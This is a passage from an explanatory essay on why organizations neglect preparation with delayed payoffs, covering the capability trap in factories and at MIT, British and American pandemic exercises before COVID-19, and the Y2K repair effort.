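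Some of this neglect was sensible. Kodak sold fewer than 1,000 DCS 100s, too few to affect the value of a company with billions of dollars in revenue. Benner suggests that analysts may focus on familiar products until a new technology affects profits, or may lack a way to value it. Her counts show what the analysts noticed, but not whether Kodak would have invested more if the analysts had been keener on digital cameras.

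Benner and Ranganathan (2011), in *Offsetting Illegitimacy*, examined whether analysts' recommendations affected companies' investment. They followed photography, telephone and newspaper companies from 2000 to 2007 and compared them with food companies, which faced no similar threat. When analysts' average recommendation for a company became more negative, its capital spending tended to fall the next year, and the link was stronger in the three threatened industries. They compared each company with itself in different years and controlled for revenue, earnings, cash and debt. Still, analysts may sometimes have downgraded a company because they expected it to run short of good investments, in which case the downgrade would have predicted the spending cut without causing it. Capital spending is also a rough measure of a response to new technology, because it includes a newspaper's new printing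 presses as well as its computers.

Some companies kept investing despite poor ratings from analysts. Ivan Seidenberg, Verizon's chief executive, told analysts in 2004 that his company "cannot be afraid of you". Benner and Ranganathan found that companies that invested heavily while their ratings worsened were more likely to announce that they would buy back their own shares, which usually raises the share price. They interpret this as a way to placate shareholders while continuing to invest. Blockbuster had little room to do the same because its loan agreements restricted buybacks and dividends.

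## Factories caught in a capability trap

A factory manager who postpones maintenance usually knows that the machines will break down more often later. The manager doesn't have to foresee a new technology or a rival's next move, and the remedy is familiar, yet many factories put it off for years. *Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems That Never Happened* (Repenning and Sterman, 2001) explains why, drawing on more than a dozen case studies in industries from chemicals to telecommunications.

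In the capability trap model, output depends on the hours people work and on capability, the usable output per hour. Capability comes from reliable machines, trained staff and sound procedures. It declines as machines wear out and staff leave, unless people spend time on upkeep. When output falls below target, managers can demand more production hours or improve the process. Process improvements last longer than the gains from extra hours, but they take months to raise a machine's yield and can take years in product development.

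Once people can't work longer hours, managers can add production time only by taking it from upkeep. This raises output at once, because the machines keep running and capability hasn't yet fallen. When capability does fall, output drops below target again, and managers take even more time from upkeep. Repenning and Sterman call this cycle the capability trap.

### Better before worse

In this invented example, a team has 100 hours a week and spends 80 on production and 20 on upkeep. Each production hour yields one unit, so output is 80 units a week. Capability falls by 5% each week, and the 20 hours of upkeep add back 0.05, which keeps it at 1. The team then spends all 100 hours on production for ten weeks before restoring the 20 hours of upkeep.

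| Point in time | Capability | Weekly output |
|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 1.00 | 80 |
| Upkeep stops | 1.00 | 100 |
| Five weeks later | 0.77 | 77 |
| Ten weeks later | 0.60 | 60 |
| Upkeep resumes | 0.60 | 48 |
| Ten weeks after that | 0.76 | 61 |

In the first five weeks the team makes about 452 units, 13% more than the usual 400. A manager who leaves for another job at that point has an excellent record. Even over ten weeks the total is about 802, against the usual 800, so a report of total output would show nothing wrong.

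Restoring upkeep then looks like a mistake, because output drops from 60 to 48 and takes ten weeks to pass 60 again. The right comparison is with output if upkeep had not been restored, which would have kept declining. By that measure, the team is ahead after only three weeks. But nobody can observe what would have happened, so the manager is likely to compare the new figures with the earlier 60.

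A cautious compromise fails in this example. If the team restores only 10 hours of upkeep, it adds 0.025 to capability each week while wear removes 0.03. Output falls to 54 and keeps falling, so the manager may reasonably conclude that upkeep does not work.

### One executive and two programs

Much of the evidence comes from a US automaker's electronic components division. *Capability Traps and Self-Confirming Attribution Errors in the Dynamics of Process Improvement* (Repenning and Sterman, 2002) compared two improvement programs there, one in the factories and one in product development, both led by the same general manager. The study used 64 interviews with 56 people, company records, and observation of the work.

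Before the factory program, managers judged line supervisors every day on how much each worker produced. Supervisors built up secret stocks of half-finished parts so they could run 800 units even when the schedule called for 700. The stocks also hid problems, because a machine could turn out many defective parts before anyone further down the line noticed. The general manager followed one product and found that it spent 18 days in the plant. Only 0.5% of that time, about two hours, added anything to the product.

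He had the plants measure and cut the waiting time between operations. The pilot plant more than halved its total production time in the first year. Between 1988 and 1995, the division's average production time fell from about 15 days to less than one. Having fewer parts in the plants freed so much floor space that the division no longer needed two of five planned new factories, which saved hundreds of millions of dollars.

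The company promoted him, and he tried to improve product development as well. He wanted 50% more throughput within two years. Engineers had to document customers' requirements before they started designing, pass regular reviews and add their work to a "bookshelf" of reusable designs. When the first pilot project began, the bookshelf was nearly empty, so the engineers had to help fill it before they could benefit. Their computers could not run the new design software, and their deadlines stayed the same. Managers also launched many extra projects because they expected productivity to rise.

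One engineer said the workload could have doubled in some cases. The engineers had to finish their designs first, much as Mercury News journalists had to put out a newspaper, and they abandoned many of the new steps. The executive in charge thought the program had met 80–90% of its goals for using new tools, but less than 20% of its goals for documentation, project management and a repeatable process. None of the engineers interviewed believed the program had made a material difference to their own job.

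Repenning and Sterman attribute the different results mainly to delay. Products took less than a month to pass through the factories, so the general manager had to defend the improvement program there for only a few months before it showed results and began to free up time. A development project took more than three years. They predict that the trap is more likely when improvements take longer to show results, when more other things change in the meantime, and when staff have less spare time. A shortage of spare time could also be a problem for overloaded bodies that test AI models.

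Delay is a plausible explanation, but the two programs differed in other ways. The factories removed waiting time, while the engineers got extra tasks and software they could not use. The same executive led both programs, so his leadership alone can't explain the difference. However, the comparison can't separate the effects of delay from those of poor preparation. The researchers also deliberately looked for dramatic successes and failures, so an ordinary program might fall in between.

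### Why managers blamed the workers

Managers in product development said the program had failed because engineers lacked discipline. One thought Western engineers were culturally less disciplined than Japanese and German ones. The engineers mostly liked the new process, and one said, "Someday I'd like to work on a project that actually uses it." But they said they had no time to follow it.

People usually look for a cause close to its effect. When a machine makes a bad part, they may blame the operator standing at it, even if the cause was maintenance missed months earlier on someone else's shift. Psychologists call the tendency to blame a person's character rather than the circumstances the fundamental attribution error, though they still debate how fundamental it is and whether it is always an error.

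Putting pressure on workers can seem to confirm a manager's belief that they were slacking. In an example from Repenning and Sterman, managers want six more productive hours per person each week. Workers find two hours by taking fewer breaks and the other four by skipping training and improvement work. The managers see output rise by six hours' worth and conclude that people had been slacking, so they overestimate the effect of their pressure by as much as a factor of three. When output later declines, they are likely to think the workers have started slacking again.

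Workers make this mistake harder to correct by hiding their shortcuts. Engineers at the automaker called their weekly progress meeting the "liar's club" because everyone claimed to be on schedule. Some managers responded by telling teams they had less time than they did. When managers discovered shortcuts, they trusted the engineers less and watched them more closely, which left even less time for improvement.

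The researchers had no independent measure of how hard the engineers worked, so the managers may have been partly right about them. Even in the six-hour example, a third of the gain comes from real slack. The factory results are stronger evidence against blaming workers. Production time fell by more than 90% after process changes, which would be hard to explain if laziness had been the main problem.

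### Why prevention earns little credit

An employee of the automaker told Repenning and Sterman that nobody gets credit for fixing problems that never happened. The benefit of repairing defective parts is easy to see because the parts take up floor space and the money spent on them appears in the company's accounts. Preventing defects leaves no such evidence, but its cost appears in this year's budget. The executive in charge of the product development program imagined a general manager telling the president that the division had missed its profit target because of a design process that would take five more years to introduce fully.

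Promotions can make this worse. Companies in the trap depend on people who rescue late projects, and reward them for it. "Frankly, that's how I got where I've gotten," one project leader told Repenning and Sterman. Over time these people fill the senior jobs, and they tend to favor others like themselves. An engineer who prevented a crisis has no rescue to show at a promotion review, just as a government may get little credit from voters for preventing a disaster.

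### Getting out at Du Pont and BP

In 1991, the chemical company Du Pont found that it spent 10–30% more on maintenance, relative to the value of its plants, than the industry's leaders did, yet its plants ran 10–15% less of the time. Years of cost cutting had reduced planned maintenance, so mechanics spent their time on breakdowns.

A team at Du Pont built a model of the problem and turned it into a role-playing game about running a plant. Players who skipped planned maintenance kept costs low for a while and then lost control of breakdowns. Players who increased it saw costs rise and production fall before both improved. By the end of 1992, about 1,200 people had taken part in its workshops. Repenning and Sterman report that direct maintenance costs fell by an average of 20% at plants that adopted the program by the end of 1993, while costs rose by 7% at 23 comparable plants that did not.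 This is the best evidence they give that a company can escape the trap, but they do not report that Du Pont chose the plants at random, and better-run plants may have been more likely to join.

BP's refinery in Lima, Ohio, started using the game in 1994. Maintenance costs rose by 30% in the first six months. Managers had already experienced this in the game, so they kept going. The average time between pump failures eventually rose from 12 months to 58.

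One team at Lima spent two weeks and $5,000 on a way to stop burning off butane, which saved $1.5 million a year. Its members had known about the problem and its solution for eight years. A lack of time can hardly explain why a two-week job waited that long. Repenning and Sterman think the workers had come to believe that there was never time for improvement and that nothing they did would make a difference. In the sequence from forecast to response, these workers knew about the problem and believed in the solution, but did not expect to be able to act on it.

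### MIT's maintenance backlog

Companies can blame shareholders for short-term thinking, as John Antioco did at Blockbuster. In *How to Save a Leaky Ship* (2015), Lyneis and Sterman looked for the capability trap at their own university, MIT, which had a large endowment, a top credit rating and no shareholders. MIT also owned its buildings, so it would keep the savings from maintaining them well.

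A 2007 engineering survey found that MIT had put off more than $1.4 billion of maintenance. Mechanics spent over 85% of their hours responding to breakdowns and complaints. Urgent problems took up about 40% of their time, compared with a recommended 10% or less. Some buildings had heating and cooling running at the same time. One mechanic said they would adjust a system until nobody complained and then walk away.

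The mechanics and their managers understood the value of preventive work. In *Green, Simple, and Profitable*, an earlier version of the study, Lyneis and Sterman trace the pressure to building occupants who wanted quick repairs and senior university leaders who cut the maintenance budget. The department then coped well enough with the smaller budget that further cuts looked safe.

Work-order records fit this account. Lyneis and Sterman estimate that mechanics closed about 10% more jobs per hour when the workload doubled relative to the available hours. They interpret this as corner cutting. The mechanics' own descriptions support that interpretation, although faster work isn't necessarily worse.

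Lyneis and Sterman also simulated how MIT could recover. An extra $5 million a year for maintenance raised the share of preventive work from about 8% to nearly 30%, but the share fell back when the money stopped after five years. Spending $750 million on renovation over five years also failed, because old buildings began to deteriorate again faster than MIT repaired them.

Spending $150 million a year on renovation until 2030 worked in the simulation, although preventive work did not start to increase until about 2016. Also spending more on maintenance for five years, choosing energy-efficient equipment and reinvesting the energy savings made the plan worth $98.5 million more, in present value, than renovation alone. That figure does not show that the $3 billion of renovation would pay for itself.

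MIT has since borrowed $1.3 billion for renovation and done more preventive work. In its biology building, repairs costing about $150,000 cut energy bills by $360,000 a year, with almost no initial drop in performance. Such a drop is common but not inevitable, and an organization that has neglected maintenance for decades may be able to start with some very cheap repairs.

### How common the trap is

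Repenning and Sterman saw these patterns in almost every organization they studied, but those organizations were not a random sample. Lyneis and Sterman chose the university as a single extreme case. *Designing sustainability programs to avoid and escape the capability trap* notes that earlier research analyzed systems that were already in the trap or had escaped it. *The Capability Trap* extends the idea to child welfare, American health care and a fatal bridge collapse in Minneapolis, again through examples. Like the case histories of failed firms, these examples cannot show how common the problem is.

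Gunawardena, Friesen and Kalaycı (2025) tested one part of the theory in an online experiment. Participants decided how much to invest in building a skill, and the best plan was to invest heavily early on. Most invested too little, and a majority behaved short-sightedly. They each made their own choices, so people may neglect capability even without a manager pressing them for output. The experiment does not show whether factories behave the same way.

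Low spending on upkeep doesn't prove that a factory is in a trap either. Some economists argue that rational managers would already have made any profitable improvement, so estimates of the missed gains must be too high. The butane example from Lima is hard to reconcile with that view, but skipping upkeep can be sensible. The team in the illustration produces slightly more over ten weeks without it, so if the factory were going to close by then, upkeep would be a waste of time.

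The capability trap also explains little about Kodak, which remained excellent at making film. Its problem was closer to what Kim, in *Why Successful Companies Fail*, calls a competence trap, in which a company relies too heavily on skills that have served it well. Better maintenance could rescue the Lima refinery because customers still wanted its fuel, but better maintenance at Kodak's plants could not have kept customers buying film.

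## Pandemic planning before COVID-19

In October 2016 the British government rehearsed its response to an influenza pandemic, which its National Risk Register ranked as the most severe civil emergency the country could face. The US government did the same in 2019. Officials in both countries found serious gaps, and COVID-19 arrived before they had closed most of them.

### Exercise Cygnus

The British rehearsal, Exercise Cygnus, lasted three days and involved more than 950 people from government departments, health services, local emergency-planning groups and prisons. In the scenario described in Public Health England's *Exercise Cygnus Report* (2020), Britain was in the seventh week of a pandemic that could affect half the population and cause 200,000 to 400,000 excess deaths. The government had ordered vaccines, but none had arrived. Most participants worked from their usual offices, while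 ministers attended simulated meetings of COBR, the government's crisis committee.

Public Health England, then the national public health agency, concluded that the country's plans, policies and capability were "currently not sufficient to cope with the extreme demands of a severe pandemic". It drew 22 detailed lessons. Some plans referred to organizations that no longer existed. Some organizations had no written plan and relied on staff who remembered the 2009 swine flu pandemic. Hospitals intended to free beds by moving patients into social care, such as care homes, but local officials doubted that social care could take them.

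In *Module 1 report* (2024), Baroness Hallett, the former judge who chairs the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, traced what happened to these lessons. She reports that a ministerial committee met in February 2017 and agreed to consider more radical ways of controlling transmission, but nobody mentioned the main conclusion of Cygnus, that the country could not cope. The committee set up a Pandemic Flu Readiness Board, whose work plan left out the radical measures, and the committee itself never met again.

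The board was short of staff within months, and its deadline slipped from early 2018 to early 2019. It held no meetings between November 2018 and November 2019, when officials were busy with Operation Yellowhammer, the plan for leaving the European Union without a deal. It next met on 23 January 2020. Matt Hancock, who became health secretary in 2018, told the Inquiry that the board's existence had reassured him because it seemed to show that "everything was in hand".

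In June 2020, 14 of the 22 lessons were still incomplete. Four months later, the government told Parliament that it had accepted all 22 recommendations and acted on each (Parallel Parliament, 2020). *About Exercise Cygnus*, from the health department (DHSC), also says that it had "taken forward" actions on all of them. Both claims can be true if starting a task counts as acting on it. Officials had finished a draft emergency law and some of the work on managing excess deaths. They had not finished planning for extra capacity in hospitals and social care, or reviewing the 2011 national pandemic strategy. One lesson, about expanding health services, led to Exercise Pica in September 2018. Pica covered the role of family doctors and other primary care, which Cygnus had left out (Public Health England, 2023).

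Britain had also rehearsed a coronavirus outbreak. Exercise Alice, in February 2016, simulated an outbreak of Middle East respiratory syndrome (MERS) that grew from three patients to 50 confirmed cases with 650 possible contacts. The participants discussed South Korea, which had quarantined about 17,000 people during a MERS outbreak the year before. They agreed on 12 actions, including a briefing paper on the South Korean outbreak and a comparison of the costs and benefits of quarantine and self-isolation. Hallett found that the health department never assigned the actions to anyone. It did not produce the briefing paper or finish the planning for quarantine, and by September it had suspended its research into quarantine in East Asia to save staff time.

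### A plan and a working capability

A working capability includes a plan for what people should do in an emergency and the trained staff, equipment and spare capacity they need to do it on the necessary scale. A finished draft of the emergency law was almost a working capability in itself, because it needed only some changes and a vote. It was one of the few parts of the Cygnus work that was ready in 2020.

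Testing was much harder to expand. Britain had a reliable test in January 2020 but too little coordinated laboratory capacity to use it widely, and officials had stopped most community testing by March (Hits Radio, *UK Covid Inquiry*, summarizing the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Test, trace and isolate (Module 7) Report*, 2026). Public Health England had never planned to test or trace contacts on a mass scale, and by "large scale" it meant a few hundred cases of a dangerous new disease. After the West African Ebola outbreak, the health service opened four centers for dangerous airborne infections, with eight beds in total.

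Britain had a stockpile of masks, gowns and other protective equipment, but the UK Covid-19 Inquiry found it inadequate and poorly managed. Officials had to buy more while other countries were doing the same. The Inquiry's *Module 5 'In Brief' summary* (2026) reports that governments across the UK bought about £15 billion of protective equipment and wasted almost £10 billion of it.

Social care provides the clearest link between a lesson that was not fully acted on and later harm. Yates (2026), a mathematician who summarized the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Care Sector (Module 6) Report* (2026), writes that English hospitals discharged about 25,000 people into care homes between 17 March and 15 April 2020. Across the UK, many were not tested, and governments did not know which homes could isolate them safely. Local officials had raised much the same problem at Cygnus. Finishing the work to fix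 it would probably have helped, although tests would still have been in short supply.

Spare capacity costs money every year, so it is harder to maintain than a plan. The health service was already full every winter before the pandemic. Newswav's *Covid-19 inquiry latest*, reporting on the Inquiry's third report in March 2026, quotes Hallett as saying that the service entered the pandemic in a "parlous state", with few beds and severe staff shortages. No emergency plan could have filled those staff shortages in a few weeks.

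Some capabilities are cheap, however. Between 2009 and January 2020, Britain committed about £3.8 million to nine "sleeping" research projects, which scientists design in advance and start when an outbreak begins. England's chief medical officer told the Inquiry that Britain put more emphasis on research early on than most comparable countries did, though Hallett does not say how much of this was due to the nine projects.

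### Crimson Contagion and the missing masks

The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) led the American exercise, Crimson Contagion, which consisted of four events between January and August 2019. The City of Chicago (2019) told its health board that the disease would be H7N9, a bird flu, spreading steadily between people. In the scenario, air travelers carried it from China, the first American case appeared in Chicago, and the World Health Organization declared a pandemic 47 days later. By then officials expected 110 million Americans to fall ill, 7.7 million to need hospital care and 586,000 to die, according to a New York Times article quoted in Political Wire's *Government Exercise Warned of Pandemic Last Year* (2020).

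HHS's draft *Crimson Contagion 2019 Functional Exercise Key Findings* (2020) reports that the federal government had too little money designated for a severe influenza pandemic. Two of the government's main plans did not explain how it would be organized if HHS led the response. HuffPost adds that leadership roles were muddled and that states and cities responded in different ways.

HuffPost also repeats the Times's finding that the Trump administration did little about many of these lessons, but the administration had very little time to act. HHS's *Crimson Contagion 2019 Functional Exercise After-Action Report* (2020) is dated January 2020, the month doctors confirmed the first American case of COVID-19. Britain had more than three years after Cygnus, so the two delays are hardly comparable.

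The mask shortage is a better example of American inaction because officials had known about it for a decade. During the swine flu pandemic of 2009, the Strategic National Stockpile, a federal reserve of medical supplies, sent out about 85 million N95 respirators, masks that filter fine particles. Its managers never fully replaced them. Congress tightened the budget in the following years, and the managers gave priority to medicines that have few other buyers, such as those for anthrax and smallpox. Hospitals could normally buy masks from suppliers, so this choice was defensible as long as hospitals did not all need them at once.

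In March 2020 the stockpile held about 12 million N95 masks. HHS estimated that the country might need 3.5 billion in a severe year-long pandemic. At that rate, the stockpile would last a little over a day, and replacing all 85 million masks would have provided about nine days' supply. A larger stockpile would have helped in the first weeks, when hospitals needed fewer masks, but after that the country needed factories that could quickly produce more.

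### Why prevention wins few votes

The political scientists Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra offered an explanation for such choices in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (2009). They compared presidential election results in US counties from 1988 to 2004 with federal spending on disaster relief and preparedness in each county. The president's party tended to gain votes in counties where relief spending rose, but preparedness spending had no detectable effect on the vote.

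Healy and Malhotra then compared preparedness spending with the damage from later disasters and estimated that each dollar spent prevented about $15 in future damage. A president who wants votes therefore has a reason to underfund preparedness even if he believes the forecast.

The $15 estimate is less certain than the finding about votes, because governments do not distribute preparedness money at random and a few very large disasters cause much of the damage. In 2019, the National Institute of Building Sciences estimated through modeling that federal grants for reducing disaster damage save about $6 per dollar spent. The return would presumably fall as governments ran out of good projects, but even $6 leaves room for a lot more spending.

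Later studies found voters more discerning. John Gasper and Andrew Reeves found in 2011 that American voters punish presidents and governors for storm damage, but respond much more strongly to what those officials do about it. Michael Bechtel and Jens Hainmueller studied the 2002 Elbe flood, after which Germany's governing party gained about seven percentage points in the affected areas. About a quarter of that gain lasted until the next election, three years later. In both studies, however, voters were mostly judging the response to a disaster that had already happened.

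Voters may also have good reasons for withholding credit for prevention. In a 2019 model by Sean Gailmard and John Patty, voters are rational but cannot easily tell whether a politician is spending money on a real threat or wasting it. They can judge relief spending more easily because they can see the disaster. If the model is right, publishing better evidence about a risk could make prevention more popular, but it would probably change little if voters are simply short-sighted.

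Voters seem to have followed the older pattern early in the COVID-19 pandemic. Damien Bol and colleagues surveyed people in 15 West European countries in March and April 2020 and found that lockdowns increased support for the party of the prime minister or president. Voters rewarded a visible response before they could know much about how well their governments had prepared.

Electoral incentives explain less about Cygnus. British voters could not reward or punish the government for how it handled the exercise's lessons, because it did not publish the report until October 2020. The Local Government Association, which represents the councils responsible for social care, obtained the report only after another organization went to court. It did not learn of Exercise Alice until 2022. Hallett lists this secrecy as a possible cause of inaction, along with staff shortages, bureaucracy and high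 turnover among officials and ministers. The government published a new pandemic strategy only in March 2026, after the disaster, and announced it in *£1 billion invested in health protection as new Pandemic Strategy published*.

### Whether COVID-19 was a predictable surprise

In a 2004 book, Max Bazerman and Michael Watkins list six typical features of a predictable surprise. Leaders know about a problem that will not solve itself. The problem is getting worse. Fixing it costs money now and brings benefits later. The cost is certain, but the disaster it would prevent may never happen. People prefer to leave things as they are. Finally, a small group gains from inaction and works to prevent change.

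The British case fits most of this list. Ministers had known about the risk for years, and Public Health England reported that local organizations were losing experience from the 2009 pandemic as staff left. But no selfish interest group seems to have lobbied against preparing. Pandemic planning lost staff to other emergencies, which is harder to condemn.

Pandemic influenza was at the top of Britain's risk register, so on paper the country had completed recognition and prioritization, the first two of Bazerman and Watkins's three stages. But officials did not allocate their time according to that ranking. One witness counted at least 32 events since 2009 that had caused the Cabinet Office, which coordinates emergency planning, to shift its priorities.

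Each of those decisions may have been reasonable. Suppose a severe pandemic has a 2% chance of starting in any year. If an official suspends pandemic work for a year to prepare for something due in a few months, there is a 98% chance that no severe pandemic starts that year. But if officials do this for 11 years in a row, each time for a good reason, the chance that one starts during that period is about 20%. Urgent work displaces preparation much as production displaces maintenance in a capability trap.

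Oliver Dowden, then a Cabinet Office minister, defended the decision to concentrate on Yellowhammer, telling the Inquiry that it had made the country "match fit" for COVID-19, partly because the government had recruited about 15,000 extra staff. He has an obvious interest in saying so, but the Inquiry also heard that Yellowhammer had increased stocks of critical medicines and improved officials' understanding of supply chains. Hallett points out that the pandemic work would have missed its deadline even without Yellowhammer.

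The theory passes this test fairly well, but the test is easy, because public inquiries examine unfinished preparations only after the emergency has happened.

### Planning for the wrong virus

Even if officials had carried out every Cygnus recommendation, Britain would have lacked much of what it needed in 2020. The exercise began in week seven of a simulated pandemic, when influenza was already widespread, so nobody practiced stopping it. None of Britain's exercises tested mass contact tracing, compulsory social distancing or a lockdown.

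This followed from the national strategy of 2011, which assumed that nobody could contain a new influenza virus. It planned for half the population to develop symptoms and 2.5% of those to die if no treatment worked, which would have meant up to 837,500 deaths in the population of 2020. When officials called Britain well prepared, they meant that it could manage deaths on this scale. Hancock, who had been responsible for the strategy since 2018, told the Inquiry that this "flawed doctrine" did more harm than planning for the wrong virus. The doctrine made more sense for influenza, which usually passes from one person to the next faster than the early strains of COVID-19 did, leaving less time to trace contacts.

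Hallett criticizes Britain both for preparing for the wrong pandemic and for failing to carry out those preparations. To the extent that the preparations were wrong for COVID-19, failing to carry them out would have done less harm. But extra capacity in hospitals and care homes would have been useful in either pandemic, and officials left that part of the Cygnus work undone.

How well better plans worked would also have depended on the people using them. NEN's *COVID verdict* (2025) reports that the Inquiry judged the response of all four UK governments "too little, too late" in its second report. Some of the harm therefore came from decisions made after the virus had arrived.

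International comparisons also cast doubt on the value of formal preparedness. In October 2019 the Global Health Security Index ranked the United States first and Britain second among 195 countries. Both later had far more COVID-19 deaths per person than New Zealand, which ranked 35th. A 2022 *Lancet* study of 177 countries found no clear link between preparedness scores and infection or death rates. Countries where people trusted the government and each other had fewer infections.

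By contrast, a 2023 study in *BMJ Global Health* found that better-prepared countries did have lower excess mortality once it adjusted for the age of each population and for unrecorded deaths. Some of the researchers had helped create the index, which gave them an interest in the result, but both adjustments are sensible. Countries with older populations should expect more deaths from COVID-19, and poorly prepared countries are likely to leave more deaths unrecorded. The index may therefore be a useful rough guide across many countries while being badly wrong about the two it ranked highest.

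Some of the places that acted fastest had recently had a serious outbreak. After 186 MERS cases in 2015, South Korea added isolation beds and a network of public and private laboratories that could expand testing quickly. Taiwan drew similar lessons from severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS), the coronavirus disease that spread in 2002 and 2003, and in 2020 it could trace and quarantine people within days of a possible exposure. Britain had only one confirmed SARS case, and Hallett thinks the mild swine flu pandemic of 2009 gave it a false sense of security.

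Experiencing an outbreak did not always keep governments prepared for the next one. SARS killed 44 people in Canada, most of them in or around Toronto. Ontario then bought about 55 million N95 masks, but by 2017 most of its stockpile had expired.

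## The year 2000 computer problem

In the late 1990s, governments and companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars to repair a computer fault, known as the millennium bug or Y2K, before it could do much damage. Many programs stored only the last two digits of a year, so 2000 and 1900 were both stored as 00. On 1 January 2000, a program that calculated ages by subtraction would give the age of someone born in 1960 as minus 60.

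The problem affected a few people before 2000. In 1992, Mary Bandar, who was 104, received an invitation to attend kindergarten in Winona, Minnesota, along with other people born in '88. SRI International's *Computer-Related Risks* also describes a driver whose insurance rate tripled when he turned 101, because the insurer's program read his age as 1 and classed him as a teenager.

### Thirty-five years of warnings

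Computer memory was very expensive in the 1950s and 1960s, and programmers expected owners to replace their systems long before 2000, as the US Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem explained in *Investigating the Impact of the Year 2000 Problem* (1999). Storing years as two digits was a sensible way to save memory in a program meant to run for a few years.

Robert Bemer, an IBM programmer, saw early that the habit would cause trouble. He had helped develop the business programming language COBOL and designed the feature that set the length of a date. In a statement held by the Computer History Museum, Bemer wrote that nobody would have had to worry if programmers had typed "PIC 9999" for the year instead of "PIC 99". In 1960 he and 47 other computer scientists began lobbying for four-digit years, according to a timeline in Time. IBM used two digits in its successful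 System/360 computer of 1964. In 1967 the White House told the National Bureau of Standards to settle the question, and the bureau, under pressure from the Pentagon, kept two digits.

Doran and Lott (2018), in *Guide to the Robert (Bob) Bemer papers*, credit Bemer with being the first to identify the problem publicly, in a 1971 article called "What's the Date?". His 1979 warning in a more widely read magazine also had little effect. Bemer founded a company that sold Y2K repairs, but not until 1997.

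In 1977 Peter de Jager, a new computer operator at IBM, told his manager that a banking system would not work in 2000. The manager laughed and answered, "This isn't going to be a problem until you're 45." De Jager told Taylor this story for the Time article *The History and the Hype*, and admitted that he had then taken much the same attitude for 13 years. In 1993 he published "Doomsday 2000" in Computerworld, a magazine for technology managers, according to EBSCO's *Y2K "Crisis"*. Two years later he was giving more than 85 lectures a year.

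The US government began serious work at about that time. Federal agencies formed a working group in late 1995, and Congress held its first hearing in April 1996, according to *Year 2000 Computing Challenge* (2000), a review by GAO, Congress's audit agency. In May 1997, with about two and a half years left, 21% of the most important systems at 24 major departments and agencies were ready.

The delay made the repair harder. Programmers kept adding to old code until, in many cases, nobody knew where the dates were. Using four digits in every new program from 1979 would probably have cost much less than searching for dates 20 years later. But the managers who paid for those programs expected to have left by 2000, so they had little reason to spend the money.

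### What made organizations act

The date had been certain since the first warning, so a fixed deadline alone cannot explain why organizations acted in the late 1990s and not before. Once the date was close, however, managers could not tell themselves, as newspaper publishers could, that the change might take another decade. Many had also seen the fault firsthand, with 44% of responding companies in a survey cited by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) in 1998 having already had some disruption from it.

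Even then, organizations found the work hard to start. A 1997 column, Gihyo's *Pacific Connection*, quotes a consultant who called the work an unplanned expense with an immovable deadline and "no sponsor". In early 1999 the Senate committee still complained that corporate boards considered Y2K a technical matter that did not need executives' attention.

The threat of lawsuits gave executives a reason to pay attention. The Australian economist John Quiggin is the best-known academic critic of the repair effort. Quiggin (2005) argues in *The Y2K scare* that an American organization that skipped repairs and then had a breakdown would almost certainly have lost in court, because jurors could understand the risk and a complete repair was available.

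The SEC, which regulates listed companies, pressed them to tell investors about the problem. Only 10% of the annual reports that companies filed in early 1997 contained the phrase "Year 2000". SEC staff issued guidance that October and strengthened it in January 1998, after which the figure rose to 70%. Many companies still gave too little detail, so the SEC issued its *Statement of the Commission Regarding Disclosure of Year 2000 Issues and Consequences* (1998), which required them to disclose how ready they were, what the repairs would cost, what could go wrong and what they would do if it did. A company was exempt only if it had finished assessing its systems and found that the fault would not matter much even without repairs.

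Some of the rise from 10% to 70% would have happened anyway as awareness grew, and a company can mention a problem without fixing it. But a chief executive who had to describe the repairs to shareholders at least had to ask the technical staff about them.

Fear of lawsuits also discouraged companies from helping each other. They worried about liability for statements about whether a product would work in 2000, and antitrust law made competitors wary of sharing information. In October 1998 Congress passed the Year 2000 Information and Readiness Disclosure Act, which limited liability for good-faith statements and eased some antitrust concerns. According to GAO, several large telephone companies then offered to share information with smaller ones, and electricity industry leaders held regional conferences on faulty chips and how to test for them. Congress did not act to discourage frivolous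 Y2K lawsuits until July 1999, so the threat of litigation lasted through most of the repair work.

Bank supervisors went further and set their own deadlines. Banks were to test their critical systems by the end of 1998, test their connections with outside suppliers by March 1999, and finish by 30 June, which left six months to fix anything that went wrong. John Hawke, who headed the agency that supervises national banks, told Congress that April that about 75% of them had fully tested their internal systems by the first deadline and 95% three months later (*Testimony of John D. Hawke, Jr*, 1999). His agency had issued 353 supervisory directives to banks with Y2K deficiencies. Mondaq's *Year 2000 bank examinations the regulators have arrived* describes a cease-and-desist order that the Federal Reserve issued against a bank in Tucumcari, New Mexico, solely over its Y2K work. By August, 99%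 of federally insured institutions had finished testing their critical systems, according to the Federal Financial Institutions Examination Council's *Regulators Report That 99% of All Federally Insured Financial Institutions are Prepared* (1999).

In 1996, a House subcommittee under Representative Stephen Horn began publicly grading federal agencies. The Department of Energy told GAO that the report cards got senior managers' attention, but bad grades did not always bring quick improvement. Peter Neumann, a computer scientist at SRI International, recalls that the Defense Department usually got an F or a D-minus, even near the end, though he attributes the grades to GAO. By December 1999, the White House budget office reported that 99.9% of the major agencies' critical systems were ready.

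Congress also provided $3.35 billion in emergency funds, and agencies could rehire retired staff without the usual cut in their pay or pension. Britain's pandemic planners, by contrast, lost staff to other emergencies. Most of these measures came within about three years of each other, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed.

### What it cost and what failed

The US Commerce Department estimated that American government and business spent about $100 billion on the year 2000 problem, of which the federal government spent $8.34 billion. Other estimates ran as high as $225 billion for the United States and from $320 billion to $500 billion for the world. These figures, from *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), the final report of the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem, are very rough. Many organizations assumed a cost of one dollar per line of code. Some of the money bought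 new computers that the owners would have needed soon anyway.

The committee collected hundreds of reports of failures from around the world and found no serious disruption, though it could not verify each report. The Pentagon could not process information from one of its intelligence satellite systems and took until 3 January to restore it fully. About 800 slot machines in Delaware shut down. Godiva's New York chocolate shop lost its cash registers for up to three hours. Some shops charged credit-card customers twice because they had not installed a free software upgrade. Repairs caused trouble too. After making changes to prevent Y2K errors, Manatee County, Florida, sent correct utility bills to 20,000 customers a month late.

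### Whether the spending was necessary

Quiggin argues that most of the money spent on Y2K was wasted. Italy's official Y2K body did not meet until February 1999. Italians repaired only critical systems, and Y2K campaigners thought those repairs were not very thorough. A British task force advised travelers to avoid Italy and Germany for five weeks around the new year. Neither country had serious trouble, and small businesses and schools that had done little reported few problems when they reopened in January.

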